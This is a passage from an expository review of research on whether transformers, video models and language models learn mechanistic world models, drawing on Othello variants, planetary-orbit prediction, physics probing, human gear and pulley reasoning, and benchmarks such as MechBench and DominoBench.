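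Their account also corrects an assumption behind the argument that prediction rewards only what distinguishes one next token from another. When the researchers blocked pre-caching during training on simpler tasks, the networks failed to learn a two-step procedure in which an early layer has to prepare information for a later prediction. Ordinary training does reward a network for keeping information that it will need only later. For example, a network processing a text about gears may benefit from keeping track of which ones touch, long before the text reaches a question about whether they can turn.

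### Several sets of rules in one network

All these networks learned one game with one set of rules. Language models learn from texts about many systems, some of which look alike but work differently. A text may describe a row of wheels for several sentences before it mentions whether teeth or belts connect them. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, studied this situation with variants of Othello:

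- **NoMidFlip** has the same rule for legal moves as the classic game, but a move turns over only the two outermost discs of a trapped line.
- **DelFlank** starts from a different position, allows any move next to one of the player's own discs, and removes trapped discs instead of turning them over.
- **Iago** is the classic game with scrambled tokens, so that the token for one square in the classic game stands for a different square in Iago.

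Researchers trained transformers of the same size as Othello-GPT on either 20 million games of one kind or 40 million games split equally between two kinds. The games in the mixed data had no token identifying their kind. All the networks scored above 0.98 on a scale where 0 means giving every move the same probability and 1 means the best possible prediction.

A mixed network could contain a separate model for each game, or it could represent both boards in the same way. To test this, the researchers trained linear probes on each game and compared the directions in the network's activity that stood for the same fact, such as "C3 is mine". A similarity of 1 means that two directions are identical, and 0 means they are perpendicular. The similarity between the classic game and NoMidFlip was about 0.95 in the early and late layers, while the similarity between the classic game and DelFlank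 was about 0.67.

For Iago the similarity was 0.03, no higher than chance. But the two sets of directions could still have the same shape, like two copies of a map with one turned round. The researchers therefore looked, in each layer, for the one rotation that best aligned all the directions of the two games. After this rotation, the similarity was 0.98. Activity in these networks has 512 dimensions, and a rotation in so many dimensions can make even unrelated sets of directions look alike. For comparison, random directions aligned by the same method reached 0.68.

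A second experiment showed that the network can use the match. The researchers fitted a single rotation to the activity from all layers together. They then gave the network a classic game, rotated its activity at one layer, and checked whether it predicted the corresponding moves in Iago. It did so almost perfectly whichever layer they rotated, except the last. The relations between the squares are therefore invariant under a change of names, which is one of the changes that Freeborn requires a model to withstand. However, the network had trained on 20 million games in each vocabulary, so it did not have to work out a new one by itself.

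Similar directions don't prove that the network uses them in the same way, so the researchers also used the probe for one game to change a disc in the network's representation of the other game's board, then checked which moves it predicted. This worked nearly as well as using that game's own probe, even for DelFlank, whose directions were less similar.

Sharing one representation raises a problem when the games conflict. The same list of moves can be legal in both the classic game and NoMidFlip but produce different boards. The best prediction is then a mixture. Suppose both games are equally likely, the classic board has eight legal moves, the NoMidFlip board has ten, and seven moves are legal on both. A shared move should get a probability of

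½ × 1/8 + ½ × 1/10 = 11.25%

A move that is legal only in the classic game should have a probability of 6.25 per cent, and one that is legal only in NoMidFlip, 5 per cent. To predict this way, the network has to track both boards and how likely each game is.

Chawla and colleagues found that the network uses nearly the same directions for both games, and that these directions diverge mainly for squares where the boards often differ. They traced the choice between the games to a small circuit in the middle of the network. Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the sequence, and a second part, which processes each position separately. In layer 4, the second part detects squares on which the two games differ. In layer 5, one component of the attention part passes this information on, and the second part processes it further.

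To test the circuit, the researchers pushed its activity towards one game or the other on sequences that fitted both. Among moves legal in only one of the games, they measured the share of probability that went to the classic game's moves. This share was 48 per cent without interference. Pushing towards the classic game raised it to 68 per cent, and pushing towards NoMidFlip lowered it to 1 per cent. The same treatment of the next most important attention component in layer 5 had no effect. In a related test, pushing layer 5 towards NoMidFlip changed the predicted moves but hardly affected how accurately probes could read the board.

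This comes closer to a test of modularity than the earlier Othello experiments because researchers could change which rules the network applied while leaving its record of the discs mostly unchanged. However, they switched between two sets of rules the network had already learned, and did not alter one rule to check whether the others still worked. The network could also represent both games' boards in the same format but update them through different mechanisms, so it might still store each game's captures as a separate collection of narrow patterns.

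DelFlank shows how much the sharing depends on the training data. Its rules are so permissive that a random DelFlank game soon contains a move that is illegal in the classic game. Out of 20 million DelFlank games, the researchers expected only about 19 to remain legal in both games after ten moves. Given one of these rare sequences, the network did not track both boards. Probes could read the classic board with about 99 per cent accuracy but the DelFlank board with only 67 per cent. Pushing the activity towards DelFlank in layer 2 raised the DelFlank accuracy to 77 per cent, but doing so in the layer that had controlled the choice for NoMidFlip had essentially no effect. The network had learned both games almost perfectly, but it tracked both boards at once only where the moves in its training data often did not reveal which game was being played.

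## Evidence from planetary orbits and video

Two well-known ways to predict a planet's position are to extend the curve it has followed so far and to work out the force that bends its path. Researchers have trained networks on planets' positions alone, then looked for signs of which method, if either, the networks had learned.

### Kepler's ellipse and Newton's force

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves around the Sun on an ellipse, with the Sun at one focal point. The line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. If T is the time for one orbit in years, and a is half the length of the ellipse in astronomical units (AU, the average distance from the Earth to the Sun), then T² = a³. Someone who has fitted an ellipse to a planet's past positions can use these laws to predict its future positions without knowing anything about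 forces.

Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses. A star of mass M pulls a planet of mass m at distance r with the force

F = GMm/r²

where G is a constant. Force equals mass times acceleration, so the planet accelerates towards the star at GM/r². Its own mass drops out, much as the middle gear's size drops out of the chain formula. To predict the path, we compute the acceleration at the current position, update the velocity, move the planet a short way and repeat.

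Suppose the Sun's mass, M, suddenly doubled while the Earth was moving in a circle of radius 1 AU. Extending the past curve would predict the same circle. To predict the new orbit with Newton's law, we only have to double M. The Earth then follows an ellipse that comes within a third of an AU of the Sun and takes about 4.6 months to complete.

| Change | Ellipse fitted to past positions | Newton's law |
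|---|---|---|
| More time passes | still holds | still holds |
| Another planet, same star | needs a new ellipse | same law, new position and velocity |
| A star of different mass | needs a new ellipse and new timing | same law, new M |
| The star's mass changes midway | fails until someone fits a new ellipse | same law, new M |
| Other planets pull noticeably | holds only roughly | same law, applied to each pair |

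On undisturbed orbits, both methods predict the same positions, so accuracy there can't show which one a network uses.

### A transformer trained on ten million solar systems

The best-known experiment on orbits comes from the paper that introduced the inductive bias probe, which tests how a network extends small new tasks. Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the resulting 20 billion tokens to predict the next positions. They computed the orbits with Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's place on its ellipse at any time, and left out the planets' pull on one another. Every planet in the data therefore stays on a perfect ellipse, so a network can predict the training data correctly by extending ellipses.

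The transformer predicted positions with an R² above 0.9999, meaning its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation. A high R² is easy to get here because planets move little between observations. Predicting that each planet stays where it was would score about 0.998. But the transformer's average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that rule's, and it could continue orbits accurately for 100 steps.

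Vafa and colleagues then trained the transformer further to predict forces. For the eight planets of our solar system, they supplied the true force at 1 per cent of the points, scaled so that the largest force on each planet was 1. The transformer predicted the force at the other points poorly, although the force always points at the Sun and weakens with distance. A simple method that looked up the two most similar labelled points and used their forces did well when given the true masses, relative positions and velocities.

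In a larger test, the transformer had to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated solar systems. The researchers looked for the law behind its answers with symbolic regression, an automated search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They ran the search on five samples of predictions and got five different formulas, including these:

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)

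Here m₁ is the planet's mass. Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from the simple method's predictions in every sample.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. But all five samples came from the same network, and if no short formula fits its predictions well, the search for a formula may return a different poor fit each time. The formulas are therefore weak evidence that the network contains several strange laws, though they are good evidence that its predictions follow no simple law.

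The simple method also had an advantage over the transformer. The force on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, but its positions usually don't reveal that mass, because the mass hardly affects its path. The transformer could learn about the mass mainly from two labelled points that the researchers supplied for each test orbit. An appendix describes another transformer, trained on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motion around each other does reveal both masses. The formula recovered from this transformer was F ∝ m₁/eʳ, which at least weakens with distance but is still not Newton's law.

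Another appendix reports tests of three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions of a planet, with the Sun at the origin, and the strength of the force at ten of them, without being told that these ten numbers were forces. Most of the models' predictions of the force at the other positions were poor.

The task is easy for anyone who thinks of gravity. The masses don't change within one solar system, so the force times r² is constant. In the example prompt, one labelled position has an r² of 728.3 and a force of 0.00002908, so the product is 0.0212. At the last position r² is 656.5, so the force is 0.0212/656.5, or about 0.0000323. These models could certainly state Newton's law when asked, so they failed because they didn't recognise that it applied.

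Newer tests instruct the model to look for a law, often one that differs from the familiar one. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) lets language models run experiments in simulated worlds. After 16 rounds in one world, Claude Opus 4.7 described a force that weakens as 1/r, which is how gravity would work in two dimensions. It can't have got this answer by repeating Newton's 1/r², although two-dimensional gravity also appears in textbooks. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) uses a world where force equals mass times velocity, so a block reaches its full speed the instant someone starts to pull it. The model has to work out the rules from 12 everyday descriptions of what an observer would see. The grading rules in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) require a proposed law to give the right predictions across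 all permitted interventions, not just match a few observed outcomes.

### Tokens, noise and short contexts

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the causes of the transformer's failure and found three.

The first was how it received coordinates. Vafa and colleagues had divided the range from −50 to 50 AU into 7,000 bins, each about 0.014 AU wide, and given every bin its own token. Each token enters the network as a list of 768 numbers, which are random before training, so the network has to learn from the data which bins are close together.

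Liu and colleagues fitted a linear probe to the trained token lists to test how well the transformer had learned the bins' coordinates. The probe recovered them with an R² of only 0.86. For bins spread evenly over 100 AU, that means a typical error of about 11 AU, more than the distance from the Sun to Saturn. Computing the force requires the distance to the star, which is hard to get from coordinates this imprecise. Still, the transformer predicted positions very accurately, so it must have recovered fine detail somewhere, perhaps in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

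In smaller experiments on sine waves, the quality of the map followed a simple formula. With V bins and D training tokens,

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

Halving the number of bins reduces the shortfall by a factor of about 2.5, and doubling the data reduces it by a factor of about 2.2. But with 7,000 bins, adding more data eventually helped little.

Giving the network coordinates as ordinary numbers avoids this problem but creates another. When the network forecasts an orbit from its own predictions, small errors build up until the simulated planet crashes into the star or flies away. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the past positions during training but still trained the network to predict the true next position, so it learned to correct imperfect inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, networks that used ordinary numbers forecast orbits more accurately than those that used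 tokens, at every amount of training data tested.

Even these networks did not represent the force precisely when they could use 100 past positions. Newton's law needs only two. If the time between observations is a short interval Δt, then

next ≈ 2 × current − previous − (GM/r³)Δt² × current

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the star. For example, a planet might move on a circle of radius 1, with GM = 1 and Δt = 0.2, the values that Liu and colleagues used. If it was at (0.9801, −0.1987) and is now at (1, 0), the formula gives its next position as (0.9799, 0.1987). The true position is (0.9801, 0.1987).

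Liu and colleagues therefore varied the context length, the number of past positions available to the network. They used linear probes to look for the force and for the ellipse's dimensions and orientation.

| Past positions | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 | less accurate |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 | more accurate |

As the context grew, the force became harder to read and the ellipse easier.

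The better forecasts with 100 positions make sense. If each recorded position is off by about 0.01, the velocity estimated from two positions 0.2 apart in time is off by about 0.07, which is 7 per cent of the planet's speed in the example. An ellipse fitted to 100 positions averages out much of this error.

This is evidence against the claim that lower prediction error leads networks to learn mechanisms whatever the data. The network with the more accurate forecasts represents ellipses, and the researchers got a precise representation of the force only by withholding information that improves prediction. But ellipses work here because every orbit in the data is an undisturbed ellipse. If stars sometimes changed mass or planets pulled noticeably on one another, extending the curve would fail, and lower error would require something closer to the force. The result therefore leaves open whether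 lower error brings mechanisms on data where such shortcuts fail.

Finding the force in the two-position network is also less surprising than it first seems. Rearranging the formula gives

acceleration ≈ (next − 2 × current + previous)/Δt²

This is a weighted sum of the network's two inputs and its output. Any network that predicts the next position very accurately from two earlier ones must therefore come close to containing the force in a form that a linear probe can read. Every star in these data had the same mass. Two positions aren't enough to determine a star's mass, so this network would fail with a star of a different mass. A third position would be enough to estimate the mass, but Liu and colleagues did not test changes of mass. Their network learned how the force depends on position around stars of one mass, which is only part of Newton's law.

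### Reading the force without retraining

In a second reply, *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) question whether the original transformer lacked a representation of the force. They repeated the experiment but left the trained transformer unchanged and used a linear probe to read the force from it. On 50 test sets with conditions outside the training range, the probe's readings had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.45 for a linear probe on the raw positions. When they instead retrained the whole network to predict forces, as Vafa and colleagues had done, the correlation fell to 0.05. For Jupiter it was about −0.9, as if the Sun were pushing the planet away.

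They blame the narrow data used for retraining, in which every star had the same mass. Retraining made the planets' speed and distance harder to read from the network's activity, while their masses remained as easy to read as before. They think the retraining damaged the knowledge that the test was meant to measure.

The probe's average error was about 25 per cent. On our solar system, the correlation for Venus was only about 0.4, and the predicted strength of the force on Uranus was off by about 70 per cent. Symbolic regression found a 1/r² term, but with a leftover expression involving distance and mass.

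Both results can be right, because the two tests measure different things. A probe shows whether the network contains information about the force, while retraining shows whether it uses that information to learn a new task. Only retraining bears on Freeborn's requirement that the system itself can use its model. But retraining on data from a single kind of star may be an unfair test, since the network can lose an ability in the process. It would be more informative than either test to edit the network's representation of the force and check whether the predicted orbit changes to match, as researchers did with Othello boards.

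### Building in the laws of motion

A network had already recovered Newton's law of gravitation from real data in 2022. Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, used 30 years of NASA data on the Sun, the planets and their larger moons, 31 bodies in all. Their graph network resembles the interaction networks described earlier and predicts each body's acceleration in four steps:

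1. For every pair of bodies, a small neural network computes a force from their relative position and two adjustable numbers, one per body.
2. The force on one body is set equal and opposite to the force on the other, which is Newton's third law.
3. The program adds up all the forces on each body.
4. It divides the total by that body's adjustable number, which therefore acts as its mass. This is Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration.

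After training the network, Lemos and colleagues applied symbolic regression to the part that computes the force. Newton's law of gravitation had the best balance of accuracy and simplicity among more than 100 million candidate formulas. The network's inferred masses were off by 9.1 per cent on average. When they replaced the network with the formula and fitted the masses again, the error fell to 1.6 per cent. The formula also predicted orbits more accurately than the network had.

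The assumptions that forces exist, act between pairs and cause acceleration were built into the network, so it only had to learn how the force depends on masses and distance. Lemos and colleagues say they could not have recovered the law without such assumptions. Their data were also more informative than those of Vafa and colleagues, because they included moons orbiting planets as well as planets orbiting the Sun, so one force rule had to work for very different pairs. Comparing the two studies therefore can't show how much of the success came from the design and how much from the data.

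Weaker assistance can help too. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained transformers of about the same size as Vafa and colleagues' on tokens from 100,000 orbits. During training, some also had to output the planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit and corresponds to Kepler's equal-area rule. Others received positions relative to the star, with or without an added component that computes the relative position and motion of pairs of bodies. Each network then forecast 128 steps. Lower numbers are better in both columns.

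| Transformer | Average squared position error | Drift in angular momentum |
|---|---|---|
| Next token only | 1.08 | 0.92 |
| With angular momentum | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| Relative positions | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Relative positions and pairs | 0.06 | 0.61 |

Results for the plain transformer varied greatly between training runs, so the size of its disadvantage is uncertain. In the last two rows, positions again became more accurate without the physics becoming more faithful. The component for pairs cut the position error by more than two thirds, but the forecasts then conserved angular momentum less well.

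Christou and colleagues also tested whether force directions learned around one star carried over when they doubled its mass. The best network outperformed the plain one, but its average agreement with the true directions was only 0.41, where 1 is perfect. They acknowledge that this hardly tests the effect of mass, because doubling the mass doubles the strength of the force, but the force still points at the star.

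Some regularities are easier to learn than the force. *JEPA-Anything* (2026) describes a network trained on simulated positions and velocities without physical labels. The frequencies in its internal activity varied with the size of the orbit to the power −1.4991, almost exactly the −1.5 given by Kepler's third law. That law relates an orbit's size to its period, so a network can learn it without representing force.

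*Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (2026) compared five network designs on eight kinds of physical system, such as fluids, under 25 test conditions. More complex data, prior training and larger models helped in some conditions but did not reliably make the networks robust to unfamiliar conditions.

### Physics in video models

A network that learns from video isn't given objects' positions, so it has to work out what is moving. In 2024 Kang and colleagues trained video generators on simulated shapes that moved and collided. They concluded that the networks imitated the closest training case instead of abstracting general laws, and failed outside the range of their training data. Given a ball at an unfamiliar speed, such a network might show it moving like the most similar ball it was trained on. Those generators were small experimental systems, so the result is weak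 evidence about today's generators.

V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta, learns by predicting its own internal description of hidden parts of a video instead of the missing pixels. Its training data include more than a million hours of internet video, according to *Probing the Latent World* (2026). In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) examined what the model represents about motion by training probes at every layer to tell possible videos from impossible ones, in which, for example, an object vanishes or a cube turns into a cone. About a third of the way through the network, the probes' accuracy jumped from near chance to between 85 and 95 per cent. It peaked in the middle layers and fell again towards the output.

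The researchers also used simulated videos of a single ball. Probes could read the ball's speed and the size of its acceleration from the earliest layers, but its direction of motion only from the layers where the jump occurred. The researchers compared the way V-JEPA 2 represents motion with a physics engine, the part of a video game that stores each object's position and velocity and updates them by general rules. A physics engine needs only two numbers to represent the ball's direction on a flat surface, but V-JEPA 2 spread this information over 40 to 50 separate directions of activity. Changing the activity along one of them left the probe's reading more than 80 degrees from the target, while changing it along all of them together brought the reading to within half a degree.

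Joseph and colleagues also found that the activity used to judge whether a video is possible hardly overlaps with the activity that represents direction. They take this as evidence that the network, unlike a physics engine, doesn't reuse the same physical variables for different tasks. The inference is weak, because a program can compute one variable from another and still store the two separately. For example, it could use the stored direction of every gear to work out whether a ring of gears locks, then record the result separately from the directions.

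The layers where the jump occurs contain components that combine information from nearby places and moments. Suppressing this local processing reduced the R² for direction from 0.97 to 0.14 and accuracy on possible and impossible videos from 78 to 62 per cent, but hardly changed recognition of objects in still images. This suggests that both abilities depend on a common step, even if their results end up in different parts of the network. The study did not examine contact or force, so it concerns how the network represents motion rather than whether it has learned what causes motion.

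Researchers mostly judge video-generating systems by the videos they produce. *WorldModelBench* (2025) gives a video one point for each of five basic requirements, including that objects don't move without a force, pass through each other or float. A video of a ball falling at half the correct rate might well get full marks. Joseph and colleagues cite *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025) for the finding that how realistic a video looks is only weakly related to whether its physics is correct.

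*Apple-π* (2026) sets a more demanding test. It gives a video generator quantities such as the strength of gravity and the bounciness of a ball, and has it show the scene at a stated time with each object's speed written beside it, so that a grader can compare the video with a calculation. Researchers also use a model's prediction error to measure "surprise" at impossible events, and *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026) examines when that is justified. An unfamiliar texture could also raise the error, even when nothing in the scene violates physics.

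The November 2026 experiments by Christou and colleagues directly tested changed conditions, using simulated videos of pendulums and springs. Two networks each received two images and forecast the next 400 steps. The baseline, a small model based on V-JEPA 2, repeatedly predicted features of the next image. The other network estimated the object's position and velocity once, then advanced them with an equation of motion whose energy function it had learned from labelled examples. For a simple pendulum, the typical error in the angle was 0.88 radians for the baseline and 0.22 for the second network. A version trained on the same labels but without an energy function had an error of about 0.25, so most of the gain came from advancing an explicit state. The energy function mainly helped to keep the pendulum's energy constant.

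The researchers then changed a pendulum with friction without updating the network's equation of motion. The table gives the typical error in acceleration, in radians per second squared.

| Pendulum | Baseline | Learned equation of motion |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 10.1 | 0.4 |
| Doubled mass | 10.5 | 1.7 |
| Longer rod | 9.9 | 2.7 |

The learned equation still did much better than the baseline, but its error grew four to seven times. Without friction, a pendulum's acceleration is −(g/L) sin θ, where g is the strength of gravity, L the length of the rod and θ the angle. A longer rod changes only L, so a modular model should need just one new number. When Christou and colleagues estimated g/L from 32 frames, the error in the angle fell from 0.75 to 0.62 radians. The textbook equation gave similar results, which suggests that much of the remaining error came from estimating the pendulum's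 state from the images.

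## Evidence from gears, pulleys and other machines

Psychologists tested people on gear and pulley problems long before anyone tried them on language models. Their experiments are useful for judging the models because people reason about machines in several ways, some of which would count as shortcuts.

### How people work out what a machine will do

Sometimes people imagine the parts moving, which psychologists call mental simulation. In *Analog Imagery in Mental Model Reasoning* (1996), Schwartz and Black showed participants a still picture of two touching gears of different sizes, each with a mark on it, and asked whether the marks would meet if the gears turned inward. The time people took grew in proportion to the angle the gears had to turn, as if they were rotating the gears in their heads. In *Mechanical reasoning by mental simulation* (2004), a review of this and similar experiments,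 Hegarty notes that people did not reason this way after learning an analytic method, or when they saw a schematic diagram instead of a realistic picture.

In these simulations, people seem to work through the machine one link at a time, like someone applying the contact rule from gear to gear. When someone pulls the rope of a pulley system, all the pulleys move at once. But Hegarty found that people took longest to work out which way the lowest pulley turned, less time for the middle one and least for the top one, which was nearest the pull. They looked at the pulley in question and the parts before it in the causal chain, but not at later parts.

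People can also know things this way without being able to put them into words. In another experiment Hegarty describes, participants judged whether water would start to pour from a wide glass and a narrow one at the same angle. They did very badly when they answered from their beliefs about water, but they were almost always right when they closed their eyes and tilted an empty glass until the imagined water would pour. A wrong explanation is therefore weak evidence that someone has no working model of a system.

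People tend to stop simulating once they have a rule. According to Davies's (2002) summary of the experiments in *Shuttling Between Depictive Models and Abstract Rules*, as participants gained experience with gear problems, they answered more quickly, gave more quantitative explanations and stopped using hand gestures. When a rule failed, they went back to imagining the motion.

The rules themselves take time to learn. Lehrer and Schauble (1998), in *Reasoning about structure and function*, interviewed 23 second graders and 20 fifth graders about gears. Several children thought that two meshed gears turn in the same direction and at the same speed. Several fifth graders worked out a general rule about direction during the interviews. According to *Context congruence*, children rarely discover the parity rule, and people new to the problem usually start by going along the row saying "clockwise,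 anticlockwise".

Even people's perception of gears seems to depend little on knowledge of contact. Pastukhov, Koßmann and Carbon (2021), in *When perception is stronger than physics*, showed 20 participants two on-screen gears whose direction of rotation was ambiguous. When the teeth interlocked, participants reliably saw the gears turn in opposite directions. When the researchers moved the gears apart, perception changed gradually with distance, rather than abruptly as it should have if it came from knowledge of contact. They found no evidence that perception took account of whether the gears could interact.

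People also misunderstand familiar machines. Lawson (2006), in *The science of cycology*, gave 81 people, few of whom cycled regularly, a sketch of a bicycle and asked them to add the pedals, the chain and the missing parts of the frame. In 44 per cent of the drawings, at least one mistake would have seriously impaired the bicycle. The chain was wrong most often. It typically ran round both wheels, so it would have had to stretch whenever the rider steered. When asked to choose from four pictures instead, 40 per cent still picked a wrong one, which suggests that poor drawing skills were not the main reason for the mistakes. Only 9 per cent of 68 cycling enthusiasts made such a mistake in their drawings.

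So if a model relies on a shortcut, that does not show it lacks something every person has. But people, at least with gears, have a second method to return to when the shortcut fails.

### Pulleys described in code

In *LLM world models are mental*, Robertson and Wolff (2025) used a method from this research to ask language models about pulleys. A system's mechanical advantage is the distance someone pulls the rope divided by the distance the weight rises. If the weight hangs from one movable pulley, pulling 2 metres of rope raises it by 1 metre. The mechanical advantage is 2, and without friction the pull needs only half the force of lifting the weight directly. Leading the rope over two more pulleys fixed to the ceiling changes the direction of the pull but not the mechanical advantage, so counting pulleys would give the wrong answer.

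The models received each diagram as the TikZ code that draws it, not as a picture. In Study 1, they had to estimate the mechanical advantage, which ranged from 1 to 5. The researchers made 30 systems, some with extra pulleys that only redirect the rope, and varied the ceiling height, pulley size and rope thickness. This produced 810 diagrams, and each model gave five estimates for each. The diagrams also contained unconnected parts as distractors, and the prompt included an instruction to ignore them.

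Study 2 paired each of the 30 systems with a jumbled one that had the same number of pulleys in random places. The models had to identify which system had the greater mechanical advantage. In Study 3, the false system looked properly connected, but pulling its rope transferred no force to the weight. Each entry in the table is the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Study 1: exact value | Study 2: working or jumbled | Study 3: working or falsely connected |
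|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 23.4 | 80.1 | – |
| GPT-4 with vision (2023) | 23.1 | 79.2 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus (2024) | 23.7 | 92.0 | 46.3 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 26.1 | 71.3 | 55.3 |
| Average | – | 80.7 | 50.8 |
| Chance | 20 | 50 | 50 |

Robertson and Wolff tested only two models in Study 3 because the exact versions of the other two were no longer available. All four models date from 2023 and 2024, so the results describe older systems, but the three studies together are a good example of how to tell a shortcut from a mechanism.

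In Study 1, the models scored barely better than they would have by giving the same number every time, which would be right in 20 per cent of cases. But their estimates were not random, since they rose with the number of pulleys and hardly changed with the rope's thickness or the ceiling's height. For GPT-4o, an increase of one standard deviation in the number of pulleys went with an increase of 0.46 standard deviations in its estimate. The corresponding figure for the true mechanical advantage was 0.14 when the other features stayed the same. For GPT-4, the figures were 0.40 and −0.04. Both models seem to have mostly counted pulleys, and GPT-4o may also have taken some account of their arrangement.

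Counting pulleys can't explain the results of Study 2, because both systems in a pair had the same number. The models' explanations were still often wrong. GPT-4 correctly chose one working system but said it had more pulleys and a longer rope. Robertson and Wolff suggest that the models represented how the parts fitted together but didn't use this in their stated reasoning. If so, the models would resemble the people who could tilt the glass correctly but not explain it. A simpler possible explanation is that randomly placing the parts left ropes ending nowhere near a pulley, which a model could detect from the coordinates without working out how anything moves.

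Study 3 removed this cue, and accuracy fell to about chance. GPT-4o's 55.3 per cent was slightly above chance by the usual statistical test. But Robertson and Wolff showed each pair ten times, five with the working system on the left and five on the right, and a model that recognises the working system should do well on the same pairs in both positions. GPT-4o's scores in the two positions had a correlation of −0.28, which was not significant and gave no sign of such recognition. The prompt may have made the task harder, since the question was which system would move the block with less force, which implied that both would move it. But the prompt in Study 2 didn't mention broken systems either, and the models still did well there.

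The falsely connected pulleys are like a gear train with one contact missing. Both have the right number of parts and look normal, and only following the force from part to part shows that they won't work. These models apparently didn't do that, at least when the pulleys were described in code. Working out a layout from a list of coordinates is itself difficult, so they could have failed before reasoning about forces.

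### Two verdicts on gears

*Probing Mechanical Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested 26 vision-language models, which take in pictures as well as text, on MechBench, a set of 155 problems about stability, pulleys, gears, levers, inertia and fluids. Each gear problem has a diagram and a question about the direction or speed of rotation.

The first version of the paper described gears as a strength of the models. Later versions describe them as a weakness, although an appendix in the current version still refers to the models' "highly accurate judgments" on gears and conveyor belts. It attributes these judgments to two simple rules, that neighbouring gears turn in opposite directions and that smaller gears turn faster. The main text reports that performance on gears was close to chance. Larger models did better overall, but the line fitted to the gear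 scores stayed at about 55 per cent regardless of model size.

The most likely reason for the change is that the two judgments rest on different evidence. The appendix covers answers to a few sample problems and their explanations, while the main text reports averages over many problems and models. A model can give both gear rules correctly and still get many diagrams wrong, so a few well-explained answers would make it look more capable than it is.

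Sun and colleagues conclude from the flat line that the design of current models may prevent the mental simulation that gear problems require. But people can solve these problems without simulation once they have discovered rules for them, and the appendix suggests the models use rules too. A model may also get a picture problem wrong only because it misread which gears touch. The flat line is also imprecise, because the 155 problems cover six areas, an average of about 26 per area, and a score of about 50 per cent on 26 problems has a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

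The comparison with people also needs care. Nine college students answered the questions, and if fewer than 80 per cent of them got a question right, the researchers changed it and tested it on new participants. This is a sensible way to remove confusing questions, but it guarantees a high human score.

### Errors of seeing and errors of calculation

A model that fails on a picture of a machine may have misread the picture, chosen the wrong principle, or applied the right one incorrectly. If it has to operate the machine, it may also click in the wrong place. *Do Vision-Language-Models show human-like logical problem-solving capability* (Triebel, Menner and Helfenstein, 2026) separated some of these possibilities using The Incredible Machine 2, a 1990s computer game in which players complete contraptions. In one, a bowling ball lands on a seesaw and launches a cat towards a mouse in a wheel.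 The mouse runs, and the wheel drives a generator.

None of the five models solved any of the six full puzzles, and none could reliably carry out a short sequence of simpler actions, such as placing one part and then flipping another. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini were the best at answering questions about the parts and what they do, but when asked to mark where an object was, they rounded the coordinates to the nearest ten, which was too coarse for accurate clicking. The five models' failure on the puzzles is therefore weak evidence about whether they understood the machines. The models were also either small or already surpassed when the paper appeared in May 2026.

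*DominoBench* (Ferrara, November 2026) provides better evidence about current models. It covers 30 models, including Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra and several versions of Gemini 4. Each problem is a still picture of ramps, seesaws, pendulums, dominoes and other mechanisms, with a few people standing or lying among them. The model has to predict who will die when someone pushes a ball, and a physics program computes the right answer.

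The problems come in pairs that differ in one quantity, which determines whether a particular person survives. In one pair, a small ball drops into a bucket on a seesaw whose spikes hang over a person, C. When the counterweight on the other arm is 1.25 squares wide, the ball outweighs it and the spikes hit C. When it is 1.5 squares wide, the seesaw doesn't tip. Claude Opus 5.5 described a plausible chain reaction in both cases but was wrong both times about whether C survives. A model that ignores the counterweight's width is right about C in exactly one of the two problems, so luck and general plausibility can't raise the score much above 50 per cent.

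Each problem comes with three increasingly specific hints. The first is a general reminder to consider quantities. The second points to the step that decides the outcome, such as whether the ball can outweigh the counterweight. The third gives the necessary calculation and its inputs but leaves the model to carry it out. Ferrara also replaced the pictures with exact written coordinates.

Without hints, the leading models were right in at most 75 per cent of the problems about the person whose fate changes between the two versions. They got everyone's fate right in both versions for at most 40 per cent of the pairs. Pointing to the deciding step helped little, so the models had not just overlooked it. Giving the Claude 5.5 models exact coordinates raised their accuracy by at most 6 percentage points, so misreading the picture was not the main problem. When the hint supplied the calculation,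 the leading models were right in 80 to 92 per cent of cases about the person whose fate changes. Small models with downloadable weights stayed near chance even with this hint.

Ferrara concludes that the models can use the deciding quantity but don't produce it on their own. But the last hint supplies more than one step, including facts that a still picture cannot show, such as the ball's speed when it reaches a ledge after passing through several other mechanisms. Without hints, a model has to work these out from the geometry and the rules of the simulated world, and an early error affects every later step. The results are consistent with a model that has learned each mechanism but can't calculate reliably through several in a row.

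That failing differs from the one in the pulley studies, where the models seemed not to follow the connections at all. It matters less for gears, because an error of a quarter of a square, or of 5 per cent in a gear's size, doesn't change which way the gear turns. DominoBench contains no gears, so a model could score low on it and still correctly answer every question about which way a gear train turns.

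### When a model writes a simulation

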